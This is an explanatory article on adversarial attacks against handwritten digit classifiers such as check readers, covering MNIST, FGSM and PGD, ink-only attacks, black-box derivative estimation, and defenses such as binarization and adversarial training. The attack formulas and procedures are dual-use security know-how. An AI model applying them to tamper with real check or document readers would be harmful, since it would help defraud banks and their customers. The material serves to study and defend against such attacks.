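# Spoofing attacks on handwritten digit recognition and defenses against them

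## How a machine reads a handwritten digit and what it means to fool it

A spoofing attack on handwritten digit recognition deliberately changes the image of a numeral so that a computer program reads a different digit, usually while a person still reads the original. The main practical concern is that banks use such programs to read the amounts on checks. Research on fooling image software took off after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Most of the work since then has dealt with color and grayscale pictures. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) described *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* as the first study of attacks on binary images, in which every pixel is either black or white. Digit images are binary or nearly so, which greatly affects what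 an attacker can do.

### From pen stroke to answer

A camera or scanner first turns the paper into a grid of pixels. In the typical system described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), one module then finds the part of the page that holds the number, and another cuts that part into images of single characters. A recognizer scores each character, and a last module uses context, such as the way people write sums of money, to pick the most plausible reading of the whole string. Cutting is difficult because the right half of a 4 can look like a 1, and the right half of an 8 like a 3, so many systems try many different cuts and keep the combination with the best scores.

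Somewhere before the recognizer, most commercial text readers also binarize the image: they compare each pixel with a cutoff and set it to pure black or pure white. Laboratory experiments on digits often skip this step and keep the grays. (Binarization wipes out faint alterations along with the grays, so it can also serve as a defense.)

The recognizer receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, ranging from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. An image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 numbers. The recognizer is a classifier, a program that converts these numbers into ten confidence scores, one for each digit, and outputs the digit with the highest score. If x is the image and F_i(x) is the score for digit i, the output is the i that makes F_i(x) largest.

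The simplest classifier that does this is linear. It holds ten lists of 784 weights, one list per digit. To score an image as a 3, it multiplies each pixel by the matching weight in the list for 3, adds up the products and adds a constant. The weights and constants total 7,850 numbers, which training adjusts using images with known labels. The method is crude because each pixel counts for or against a digit regardless of its neighbors, and it misreads about 12% of the digits in the standard test.

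A convolutional network does much better. It slides small detectors over the image, each covering a patch of a few pixels, and then combines their outputs over several layers, so that it responds to strokes and corners wherever they happen to fall. LeNet-5, the network that LeCun and colleagues built for reading checks, has about 60,000 adjustable numbers and got the error below 1%. (Its ten outputs were penalties, so the lowest one won. The principle is the same.)

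### MNIST and its gray edges

Nearly every experiment on fooling digit readers uses the standard test, MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The name is short for "modified NIST", after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST (1995) collected handwriting from 3,600 people on sample forms and published about 810,000 images of single characters with hand-checked labels. NIST scanned the forms at 300 dots per inch as binary images, so the source images for MNIST were black and white, with no gray.

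The gray came from shrinking. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, explain that they scaled each black-and-white digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, and then placed it in a 28 by 28 frame with the digit's center of mass in the middle. The exact recipe later went missing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed it and traced each digit back to its source, a binary image of 128 by 128 pixels. The old code, they found, worked out how much of each source pixel fell inside each new, larger pixel. Suppose a new pixel covers a patch of 5 by 5 source pixels, and ink fills 10 of those 25. The new pixel then gets the value 0.4, or 102 on the scale from 0 to 255 that the MNIST files use. Patches that lie wholly inside a stroke come out black and patches on blank paper come out white, so the grays collect along the edges of the strokes. (Not quite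 all of them: a small defect in the code also left faint regular patterns inside thick strokes.)

A gray pixel in MNIST therefore shows where the edge of a stroke ran, more finely than the 28 by 28 grid could otherwise show, and has little to do with pen pressure. EMNIST, a larger set that adds letters and that some of the attack studies use, has gray edges for a similar reason. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (*EMNIST*, 2017) made it by slightly blurring the binary scans, cropping and centering each character, and then shrinking the result to 28 by 28.

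MNIST mixes the writing of Census Bureau employees, which is neat, with that of high school students, which is less so. Its makers set aside 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with no writer in both groups. They had prepared 60,000 test images and released only a sixth of them. Yadav and Bottou recovered the other 50,000, which gave them a way to check whether two decades of tuning against the same 10,000 digits had flattered the published results. It had, a little:

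| Classifier | Error on the 10,000 standard test digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors (goes by the three most similar training images) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine (seeks the widest margin between classes) | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network | 0.41% | 0.51% |

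An error of 0.41% means 41 misread digits out of 10,000. LeCun and colleagues printed the 82 test digits that a version of LeNet-5 got wrong, and while several were perfectly legible, others were ambiguous to anybody. Cohen and colleagues remark that once accuracy passes 99.7%, one may start to doubt the labels rather than the classifier. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that people recognize essentially all the digits and that MNIST is widely considered too easy for current research.

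That is surely right for ordinary recognition, but all these figures describe digits that nobody has tampered with. A classifier can do very well on those and still fail badly on digits altered to cause an error.

### What counts as fooling the classifier

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small convolutional network that read 98.63% of the MNIST test digits correctly. It correctly read one image of a 7 with confidence 0.9986. They then altered the image, changing no pixel's brightness by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network read it as a 1 with confidence 0.7069.

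The altered 7 is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed to make a classifier get it wrong. The attack succeeds if any other digit scores higher than the 7, even if the 7's score is still far from zero. Since the ten scores sum to 1, their average is 0.1, and a wrong digit could in principle have the highest score with barely more than that.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong digit, while a targeted attack must make it return a particular wrong digit, such as a 9 in place of a 1. Balkanski and colleagues write both as search problems. Let y be the correct digit and k the largest number of pixels the attacker is willing to change. The untargeted attacker searches all images x′ that differ from the original in at most k pixels for the one with the lowest F_y(x′). The targeted attacker, who wants digit t, searches the same images for the one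 with the highest F_t(x′). The targeted attack is harder because any image that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, but not vice versa.

How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal weights. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the attacker can then calculate the derivative of each output with respect to each pixel, such as how fast the score for a 7 would rise or fall if pixel 300 got slightly darker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images, called queries, and see the classifier's output. Some systems return all ten scores and some return only the winning digit, which gives the attacker much less information. Studies of black-box attacks usually count queries because they can cost money, or draw attention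 if there are thousands of them.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only an ordinary user's access. They defend the white-box assumption, though it is a strong one, as a way to test against the worst case. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. In these, the attacker may know the network's design but not its weights, for example.

The usual term for all of this in the security literature is "evasion". "Spoofing" is a looser word. The patent application *Detection and Mitigation of Cyber Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, by the same group (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2021), uses it in two senses within a single paragraph. Here a spoofing attack always means altering the image of a numeral so that a classifier reads a different one. Biometric forgery, such as holding a fake fingerprint to a sensor, is different because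 the forger wants to pass for a particular person. Spoofing on a computer network means posing as another device or user, and need not involve an image. A spoofing attack also differs from poisoning, which corrupts the data a classifier learns from, because it changes only the image given to a trained classifier.

### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker who could redraw the whole image could turn any digit into any other, but that would not count as fooling the classifier. Studies therefore limit the size of the change, which they measure in different ways. The example below shows a 3-by-3-pixel image with a vertical stroke down the middle, along with two altered versions. Both change the same two pixels, one at the top right and one at the bottom of the stroke.

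```
original       shaded            flipped

0  1  0        0   1    0.3      0  1  1
0  1  0        0   1    0        0  1  0
0  1  0        0   0.6  0        0  0  0
```

The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, which is 2 for both versions. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. It is 0.4 for the shaded version, where the lower pixel went from 1 to 0.6, and 1 for the flipped version. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 for the shaded version and √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 for the flipped version.

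Which of two changes is bigger can depend on which of these measures is used. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Flipping eight pixels from one extreme to the other gives an L0 distance of 8, an L-infinity distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 2.8. The two changes are the same size by L2, although the first looks like a slight haze over the whole picture and the second like eight hard specks. A claim that a classifier withstands changes "up to 0.3" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which distance the number refers to.

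L0 is the natural distance measure for binary images. Flipping a pixel always changes its value by exactly 1, so k flips give an L0 distance of k, an L2 distance of the square root of k, and an L-infinity distance of 1 for any k above 0. L2 therefore adds no information to the count of flipped pixels, and L-infinity shows only whether any pixel changed.

An attacker can change a binary pixel only by flipping it between black and white. A pixel in an ordinary grayscale image can change by as little as 1/255 of the range, and the patent application puts the usual changes in attacks on such images between 1/255 and 10/255. A flip is therefore about 25 to 255 times as large as these changes. Computing a faint gray change and then rounding it to black and white doesn't help, because a blank pixel that has moved from 0 to 0.04 rounds back to 0. White-box access is also less useful, because a derivative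 describes the effect of a very small change, which a binary pixel doesn't allow.

So the attacker no longer chooses how much to shade each pixel, only which pixels to flip. An MNIST-sized image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 2.4 trillion sets of five, far too many to try one by one. Many of those sets would also be easy to notice. A black pixel alone on blank paper looks like a speck of dirt, while one at the edge of a stroke looks like the mark of an uneven pen, yet the L0 distance is 1 in both cases.

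## Turning gray pixels black or white as a defense

Most attacks on gray digit images shade many pixels by a small amount, and binarization undoes most of this shading. On MNIST, the defense works almost perfectly against attackers who don't account for it. Attackers do much better if they know about the cutoff or make a few large changes instead of many small ones.

### Shading a digit until the classifier errs

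The two standard attacks need white-box access because they use derivatives of the loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct digit a high score and large when it doesn't. The attacker tries to make the loss as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, does this in one step:

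```
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))
```

Here ∇L(x) is a list of 784 derivatives, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets darker. The attacker uses only their signs, darkening each pixel by ε if its derivative is positive and lightening it by ε if negative, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. With ε = 0.15, a blank pixel either rises to 0.15 or stays at 0, and a pixel of full ink either falls to 0.85 or stays at 1.

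Ignoring the sizes of the derivatives makes sense under an L-infinity limit, which applies to each pixel separately. Even a pixel that hardly matters can move the full distance without limiting how far the others can move. If the derivatives stayed constant along the way, the loss would rise by ε times the sum of their absolute values, minus any reduction from clipping at 0 and 1. Hundreds of tiny effects therefore add up to a large increase in the loss.

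But the derivatives don't stay constant. They describe the loss at the original image, and they become less accurate as the image moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the derivatives after each. (The attack actually climbs the loss, so the name is a little confusing.) It starts from a random point within the limit, takes a step of size λ, and then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

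```
x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + λ · sign(∇L(x(t))) )
```

Π denotes pulling each pixel back to within ε of its starting value. If a pixel started at 0.40 and ε is 0.15, it ends up between 0.25 and 0.55, however many steps the attack takes.

Hummel and colleagues ran both attacks on their small undefended network, using 20 steps of 0.01 for PGD:

| Largest change to any pixel (ε) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
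|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Very faint shading causes few errors. PGD's extra computation helps the attacker most in the middle of the range, and at 0.30 either attack fools the network almost every time.

A larger network is no safer. In *QShield*, Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 that read about 98% of untouched MNIST digits correctly, allowing changes of up to 32/255 (about 0.125). A ten-step attack related to PGD cut accuracy on 500 test digits to 11.8%. They then ran 11 attacks, some with 100 steps, and counted a digit as correct only if the network read it correctly under all of them, which lowered accuracy to 3.0%. The ten-step attack was too short to explore the whole range of allowed changes, so testing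 with it alone would have made the network look about four times as robust as it was.

### What a cutoff erases

Suppose the digit reader binarizes each image before classifying it, turning pixels of 0.5 and above black and the rest white, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3. Blank pixels still come out white because they can rise only to 0.3, and fully inked pixels still come out black because they can fall only to 0.7. But a gray pixel at 0.25 can reach 0.55 and turn black. A pixel can cross the cutoff only if it starts within ε of it, which here means between 0.2 and 0.8.

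MNIST has few gray pixels. In an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and that only 6%, or about 47 of the 784, lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The binarized versions of an average digit and its altered copy can therefore differ in at most about 47 pixels. Most of those pixels lie along the edges of strokes, so the attacker can do little more than make strokes slightly thicker or thinner.

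If an image had no pixels within ε of the cutoff, every altered version would binarize to the same picture, and no attack within the limit could work. Here 47 pixels can flip, so an attack isn't ruled out. The calculation doesn't show whether flipping them would fool the classifier, but if a dozen well-chosen flips are enough, the 47 may well include a suitable dozen.

The protection also ends abruptly. Pixels at exactly 0 and 1 are completely safe as long as the limit stays below 0.5. Once the limit passes 0.5, all of them can cross, and the attacker can produce any binary image at all. (Binarization can also cause trouble with no attacker's help, when two different digits look identical after thresholding.)

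### Binarization as ordinary preprocessing

Document scanners and text readers binarized images long before anybody thought of it as a security measure. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether altered digits would survive this ordinary treatment. They took 10,000 digits that FGSM had altered to fool a LeNet network. For each digit, the attack had raised ε only until the network made a mistake, so the network's accuracy on the whole set was zero by construction. They then imitated the imperfections of scanning, one at a time, and counted how many digits the network read correctly again:

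| Treatment of the altered digits | Read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random noise | 28.41% |
| Slight blur | 58.60% |
| Shift by one column | 65.29% |
| Crop by one pixel and resize | 78.28% |
| Binarization | 99.24% |

Graese and colleagues binarized the images with Otsu's method, which chooses a cutoff for each image from the distribution of its gray values. This barely lowered accuracy on untouched digits, from 98.96% to 98.76%. Accuracy was just as high, at 99.24%, on a second set of 10,000 digits from an attack that scales the raw derivatives instead of taking their signs. They suggested that much of the power of adversarial examples on digits comes from feeding grays to a network that has learned from nearly black-and-white images. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

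The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The attacks targeted the network without the binarization step, so the attacker did not know of the defense. The attacks also stopped at the smallest change that worked, which is the easiest kind to erase. Graese and colleagues made an exception for an attacker who submits an image file directly, with no scan in between. They conceded that binarization alone might not remove some other kinds of noise, but the speck removal common in document processing probably would.

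### Training on altered digits

In 2017 Madry and colleagues took a different route, adversarial training. For each batch of training digits, the training program runs PGD against the classifier as it currently stands. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered digits, using their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch. Written as a formula, the program looks for weights θ that solve

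```
min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(θ, x′) ]
```

The attacker solves the inner maximization, which PGD does approximately, and the defender solves the outer minimization. On MNIST, Madry and colleagues trained their network with ε = 0.3. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) later measured 88% accuracy for that network under changes of up to 0.3, compared with 0% for an ordinary network.

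Training works this well only if it uses a strong attack. FGSM takes much less computation than PGD, but Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM can learn to make FGSM fail without getting any better at reading altered digits. The loss curves so sharply around each image that its derivatives there poorly predict the loss further away. Before one of their MNIST networks was trained on FGSM, FGSM achieved 17% of the loss that a strong iterative attack could reach. After training, it achieved 0%, while the stronger attack still found plenty of errors.

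In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) cite evidence from Madry and colleagues that a network learns threshold filters from PGD training on MNIST. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below some value and a positive number above it, so the first layer removes faint shading on blank paper. This is close to binarization, but the network needs a great deal of computing to learn it.

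Tramèr and colleagues defended an ordinary convolutional network without adversarial training by binarizing its inputs. They then attacked it by repeating FGSM in small steps, with full knowledge of the network and changes of up to 0.3. The error was at most 11.4%, about the same as Madry and colleagues had achieved with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found it puzzling that adversarial training takes so much effort to produce such a simple solution.

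Schmidt and colleagues tried building the filters in by hand. They replaced the first layer of a network with two fixed operations on every pixel:

```
max(0, x − ε)    and    max(0, x − (1 − ε))
```

With ε = 0.3, the layer outputs 0 and 0 for a blank pixel. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.3, the output stays the same. A pixel of full ink gives 0.7 and 0.3. If an attacker lowers it to 0.7, it gives 0.4 and 0, which is weaker but still clearly different from blank paper. The layer therefore does less than true binarization, since it removes changes to the background but only reliably keeps altered ink distinct from it.

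They then trained networks on subsets of MNIST of various sizes. With the fixed layer, a network needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under attack. Even a network trained only on unaltered digits came close to the best results of the time against changes of up to 0.1. The original network could in principle have learned the same filters, so the layer only removed the need to learn them.

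Schmidt and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the savings. They compare two artificial kinds of image, each with d pixels and two classes. In both, a single example is enough to learn to tell the classes apart when there is no attack. In the first kind, pixel values scatter around the class average in a bell curve, and any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d to tell the classes apart under attack. In the second kind, every pixel is pure black or white and matches the pattern of its class somewhat more often than not. A single example is still enough under attack if the classifier thresholds its input, because thresholding exactly restores the original image if no pixel changes by more than half the range. MNIST looks much more like the second kind.

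### Why this fails on color photographs

Schmidt and colleagues tried their threshold layer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, and found that it made no significant difference. With adversarial training, their network learned to withstand attacks on almost all of its training photographs but only 47% of new ones, compared with around 90% on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no equally simple way to clean up attacked images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

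This defense is harder to use on photographs than on MNIST digits. If a photograph's pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.3 could push 60% of the pixels across a cutoff of 0.5, ten times the share in MNIST. Attacks on photographs usually stay within a much smaller limit, 8/255, which could push only about 6% across. But converting a photograph to pure black and white removes most of the color and shading that a classifier needs to recognize what is in it. Restoring the shading takes more cutoffs, and each one lets an attack flip about another 6% of the pixels. A single cutoff is enough for MNIST because digits lose almost nothing when their grays are removed.

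### Other kinds of change

All the successes so far are against L-infinity attacks. Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks on an ordinary network, one with binarized inputs, and the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. They were also introducing their own classifier, which models how each digit is drawn. For each digit, they kept the smallest successful change any attack found. In each cell below, the first figure is the size of change at which half the digits are misread, and the second is the accuracy at a fixed limit on the size of change.

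| Network | Untouched digits | L-infinity (limit 0.3) | L2 (limit 1.5) | L0 (limit 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9 pixels; 19% |
| Binarized inputs | 98.5% | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11 pixels; 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4 pixels; 0% |

The attackers in these tests knew about the binarization. The cutoff's derivative is zero nearly everywhere, so an attack such as PGD can't use it to determine how to change the pixels. Schott and colleagues got around this by calculating the derivatives as though the cutoff weren't there. When an attack succeeded, they also made the change smaller by setting each pixel either to its original value or to exactly 0.5, without affecting the binarized image.

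They concluded that adversarial training does "not much better than simple input binarization". That is right for the typical digit, since both networks misread half the digits at a limit of 0.34. But at exactly 0.3, the limit used in training, adversarial training is ahead by 24 percentage points. Its accuracy then drops from 88% to 50% between 0.30 and 0.34, so the advantage is confined to a narrow range.

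The 64% for binarized inputs is also well below the 88.6% that Tramèr and colleagues' experiment implies. This comparison is rough because the two networks weren't identical. But Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and counted the best one for each digit, so their figure is the safer estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

Measured by L2 distance, binarization made the network slightly less robust than it was with no defense. This makes sense because a cutoff at 0.5 erases small changes to pixels far from that value and magnifies small changes to pixels near it. A pixel at 0.3 needs only another 0.2 to become fully black. Changing twenty such pixels by that amount gives an L2 distance of √(20 × 0.04), or about 0.9, but completely flips all twenty in the classifier's input.

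The adversarially trained network did better by L2, though far less well than people had thought. Madry and colleagues had reported that a typical digit took an L2 change of more than 5. Schott and colleagues reduced this to 1.4 with an attack that uses the classifier's predictions but no derivatives. Attacks that use derivatives probably failed because the output of the network's learned threshold filters, like that of a fixed cutoff, doesn't change when blank pixels change slightly. Neither kind of thresholding removes pixel flips, and by L0 distance the network was more fragile than an ordinary one. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the digits.

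Both defenses also weaken when the attacker combines shading with another kind of change. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating each digit by 20 degrees caused less than 5% error on its own. When they then applied the same 0.3 attack to the rotated digits, both the binarized and the adversarially trained network fell to 65% accuracy. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, both fell below 50%.

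### Gray levels and cutoffs in recent tests

Adversarial training was still far ahead in 2026, when Azimi and colleagues compared it with a newer defense that adds random noise to the image and mixes in the output of a simulated quantum circuit. On MNIST with changes of up to 32/255, the newer defense gained 3.3 percentage points over an undefended network, a difference that could be due to chance. Adversarial training did 87.1 points better than the newer defense. The researchers designed their attacks around the newer defense and had full access to every network, so an attacker's lack of knowledge didn't help either defense.

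Hummel and colleagues tested a milder version of binarization. They rounded every pixel to one of 16 gray levels in digits that PGD had altered at ε = 0.15. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.6%, and repeating the attack from different random starting points gave nearly the same improvement each time. The network still misread more than half of the digits, even though they had been altered to fool the undefended network, without knowledge of the rounding. Most of the attack's shading remains after rounding because the 16 levels are only about 0.07 apart. For example, a blank pixel that the attack has shaded to 0.15 is rounded to about 0.13.

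The number of gray levels therefore matters greatly. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) varied it without changing the rest of the classifier in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*. Their classifier has no weights. During training, it records which patterns of black and white occur in fixed groups of pixels, using a separate set of lookup tables for each digit. It scores a new image by counting how many of the image's patterns appear in each digit's tables. Because the tables hold only black-and-white patterns, the classifier must first compare each pixel with one or more evenly spaced cutoffs. It correctly reads about 95% of unaltered digits, well below the accuracy of a convolutional network.

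| Cutoffs per pixel | Accuracy on untouched digits | Pixels that a change of 0.15 can push across a cutoff | Success of borrowed PGD attacks | Success of a search aimed at the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 95% | 2.9% | 4.18% | 62.0% |
| 2 | about 95% | 6.1% | 8.22% | 75.5% |
| 4 | about 95% | 10.3% | 17.12% | 90.0% |
| 6 | about 95% | 100% | 30.80% | 95.0% |

The jump to 100% comes from the blank pixels, which make up 81% of the pixels in the test set. A blank pixel can change by only 0.15, which is too little to reach the lowest of four cutoffs, at 0.2. With six cutoffs, the lowest is at 1/7, or about 0.143, and every blank pixel can cross it.

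The attacker in the borrowed attacks doesn't take the cutoffs into account. Coutinho and colleagues trained an ordinary network to imitate the lookup classifier's scores, altered digits with PGD until the imitation misclassified them, and then tested the real classifier on those digits. With one cutoff, the real classifier misclassified only about one in 24. By this test alone, binarization would look nearly as good as it did to Graese and colleagues ten years earlier.

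The position of the cutoffs matters as well as their number. A related classifier sets six cutoffs for each pixel according to the statistics of the training images, which bunches them around the most common values. Random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 reduced its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%, no better than guessing. When Coutinho and colleagues spaced the six cutoffs evenly and changed nothing else, the same noise had no measurable effect.

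The search in the last column is the work of an attacker who knows where the cutoffs are. It picks a pixel at random, moves it just across the nearest cutoff on one side, and checks the classifier's scores. It usually keeps the move if the correct digit's lead shrinks, and sometimes keeps it anyway to avoid getting stuck. It may try up to 5,000 moves per image, within a total L2 distance of 3. (Coutinho and colleagues ran it on 200 digits and counted the few that the classifier misread from the start as successes. Leaving those out lowers the 62.0% only to 60.2%.)

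This limit is looser than the L-infinity limit of the borrowed attacks in that it lets single pixels change a lot. Moving a blank pixel up to a cutoff of 0.5 uses 0.25 of the 9 units of squared distance allowed, so the attacker can move about 36 pixels this way. With six cutoffs, the same limit lets the attacker move about 441 blank pixels past the first cutoff. A single cutoff therefore leaves the attacker far fewer options, but the search still beat it on most digits. Each of the 36 moves becomes a complete pixel flip in the classifier's input, and no choice of cutoff can undo that.

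## Attacks that change only the ink

Attacks such as PGD treat blank paper and ink alike, so much of their shading lands on the blank paper around a digit and looks like dirt. *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) presents an attack that changes only pixels that already hold some ink. In the paper's first example, DeepFool, a standard attack that looks for the smallest L2 change, made a small network classify an MNIST 7 as an 8 but left gray smears across the background. The ink-only attack caused the same error without marking the background.

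Beerens and Higham argue that the altered ink looks natural because a blotchy pen, imperfect paper or uneven pressure could have produced it. They judged this by eye and ran no test with human readers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method* that signatures also sit on clean backgrounds, where any added noise stands out.

Keeping the background clean requires a larger change to the image. In an example from Higham's slides *When AI goes Awry*, where a digit is misread as an 8, DeepFool's change was 12.5% of the size of the image, measured by L2 norm, and the ink-only change was 26.3%. Lightening the whole digit evenly by about a quarter would be as large a change as the ink-only one.

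### Limiting each pixel to a fraction of its own value

If x_i is the value of pixel i and Δx_i is the change to it, the attack requires for every pixel that

```
|Δx_i| ≤ ε · x_i
```

Each pixel can change by at most ε times its value. With ε = 0.2, a pixel of full ink can fall from 1 to 0.8, and a gray pixel at 0.4 can move between 0.32 and 0.48. A blank pixel has a value of 0, so it can't change at any ε. The attacker looks for the smallest ε at which some permitted change makes the classifier output the wrong digit.

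This depends on storing blank paper as exactly 0, as MNIST does. If an image stored paper as 1 and ink as 0, the same rule would keep the ink fixed and let the attacker change the background. The background of a raw scan rarely has one exact value, so an attacker would first have to mark which pixels count as background. The attacker can do this by replacing x_i on the right-hand side with any chosen tolerance for each pixel.

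The idea comes from numerical analysis, where the backward error of an inexact answer is the size of the smallest change to the input that would make the answer exactly right. Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021) applied this to classifiers in *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, treating the wrong digit as the answer that the changed image should produce. They measured the change by its L2 size, which Beerens and Higham replaced with the limit on each pixel.

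No formula gives the smallest change directly, because a network's scores depend on the pixels in a complicated way. The attack therefore uses a straight-line approximation:

```
F(x + Δx) ≈ F(x) + A·Δx
```

Here F gives the network's ten raw scores, before it converts them to confidences, and A is a 10-by-784 table of derivatives, one for each score and pixel. Each pixel changes by Δx_i = x_i · v_i, where v_i is the fractional change. The attack minimizes the largest absolute value of these fractions while keeping the target digit's predicted score at least as high as the other nine. Standard software can solve this problem because the predicted scores are linear in the fractions.

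Like PGD, the attack therefore moves in small steps. In each round it applies a tenth of the calculated change, then solves the problem again. Beerens and Higham found that about 30 rounds were enough. At the end, the attack tries many multiples of the change it has found and keeps the smallest one that makes the network classify the image as the target digit. The attack fails if no multiple works before the change is as large as the image itself.

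This attack, the paper's Algorithm 3, leaves blank pixels unchanged and minimizes the largest fraction by which any other pixel changes. Once one pixel has changed by 20%, changing all the other inked pixels by 20% doesn't increase that maximum, so large areas of black turn visibly gray. Algorithm 4 also leaves blank pixels unchanged, but it minimizes the L2 size of the change instead.

A made-up three-pixel image shows the difference. The wrong digit scores 1.2 points lower than the right one. The table gives the values each method would choose if the straight-line approximation were exact.

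| Pixel | Original value | Effect of one unit of added ink on the gap | Smallest L2 change, any pixel | Algorithm 3 | Algorithm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ink pixel | 1 | widens it by 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Second ink pixel | 1 | widens it by 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Blank pixel | 0 | narrows it by 5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 size of the change | | | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

An unrestricted attack needs the least change when it mostly smudges the blank pixel. Algorithm 3 lightens both ink pixels by 30%, although lightening the second has little effect. Algorithm 4 mainly lightens the first.

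Algorithm 4 also drops the limit on the fraction, so a faint gray pixel at 0.1 could rise to 1. It can darken the gray pixels at the edges of strokes, so Beerens and Higham's statement that it "may only take away ink" isn't strictly true. But pixels in the middle of a stroke are already almost as dark as they can be, so the attack can do little there except remove ink.

### Results on MNIST

Beerens and Higham attacked three networks. Two had a single hidden layer of 100 units and classified 97% of the test digits correctly, and the third was a convolutional network that classified 99% correctly. For the main comparison, they took 100 images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong digits, which made 900 attacks.

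They compared the sizes of the changes and gave no overall success rate, but they wrote that realistic attacks "were very likely to exist for any input". As expected, the attack that could change any pixel needed the smallest L2 changes. Algorithm 4 needed larger ones, and Algorithm 3 did poorly by this measure. In the untargeted comparison, their unrestricted attack slightly beat both DeepFool and a version of PGD that limits L2 distance. This suggests that the ink-only attack needs larger changes because of the restriction, not because the search is weak.

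The convolutional network was harder to fool than the simpler networks when the attack could change any pixel. Under Algorithm 4, it was harder to fool only on the few most resistant images, and most digits were as vulnerable as before.

The restriction also affects which mistakes are easiest to cause. Beerens and Higham attacked 1,000 images and recorded which wrong digit took the smallest change to reach:

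| Original digit | Easiest wrong digit, any pixel | Easiest wrong digit, ink only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (38%) | 5 (49%) |
| 1 | 3 (42%) | 2 or 8 (19% each) |
| 2 | 3 (57%) | 3 (52%) |
| 3 | 5 (57%) | 5 (48%) |
| 4 | 9 (64%) | 9 (36%) |
| 5 | 3 (53%) | 3 (40%) |
| 6 | 5 (52%) | 5 (39%) |
| 7 | 2 (40%) | 3 (38%) |
| 8 | 3 (40%) | 3 (28%) |
| 9 | 7 (42%) | 4 (63%) |

The clearest shift is in the 9s. Removing the top of a 9's loop leaves an open-topped 4, and the share of 9s that were easiest to turn into a 4 rose from 23% to 63%. The reverse change, from 4 to 9, became less common. A 1 has no obvious part to remove that would leave another digit, so its results are spread fairly evenly. Beerens and Higham also point out that 3s became more likely to turn into 7s, but the share rose only from 4% to 10%, or by roughly six images out of about 100. They don't discuss the larger shift from 6 to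 4, which rose from 2% to 29%.

### Attacking without seeing inside the network

The attack needs derivatives, which a black-box attacker can't compute exactly but can estimate. Beerens and Higham raised one pixel at a time by 0.001, recorded how much each of the ten scores changed, and divided each change by 0.001. They got essentially the same results as with exact derivatives and concluded that the attacks "work equally well in a black box setting".

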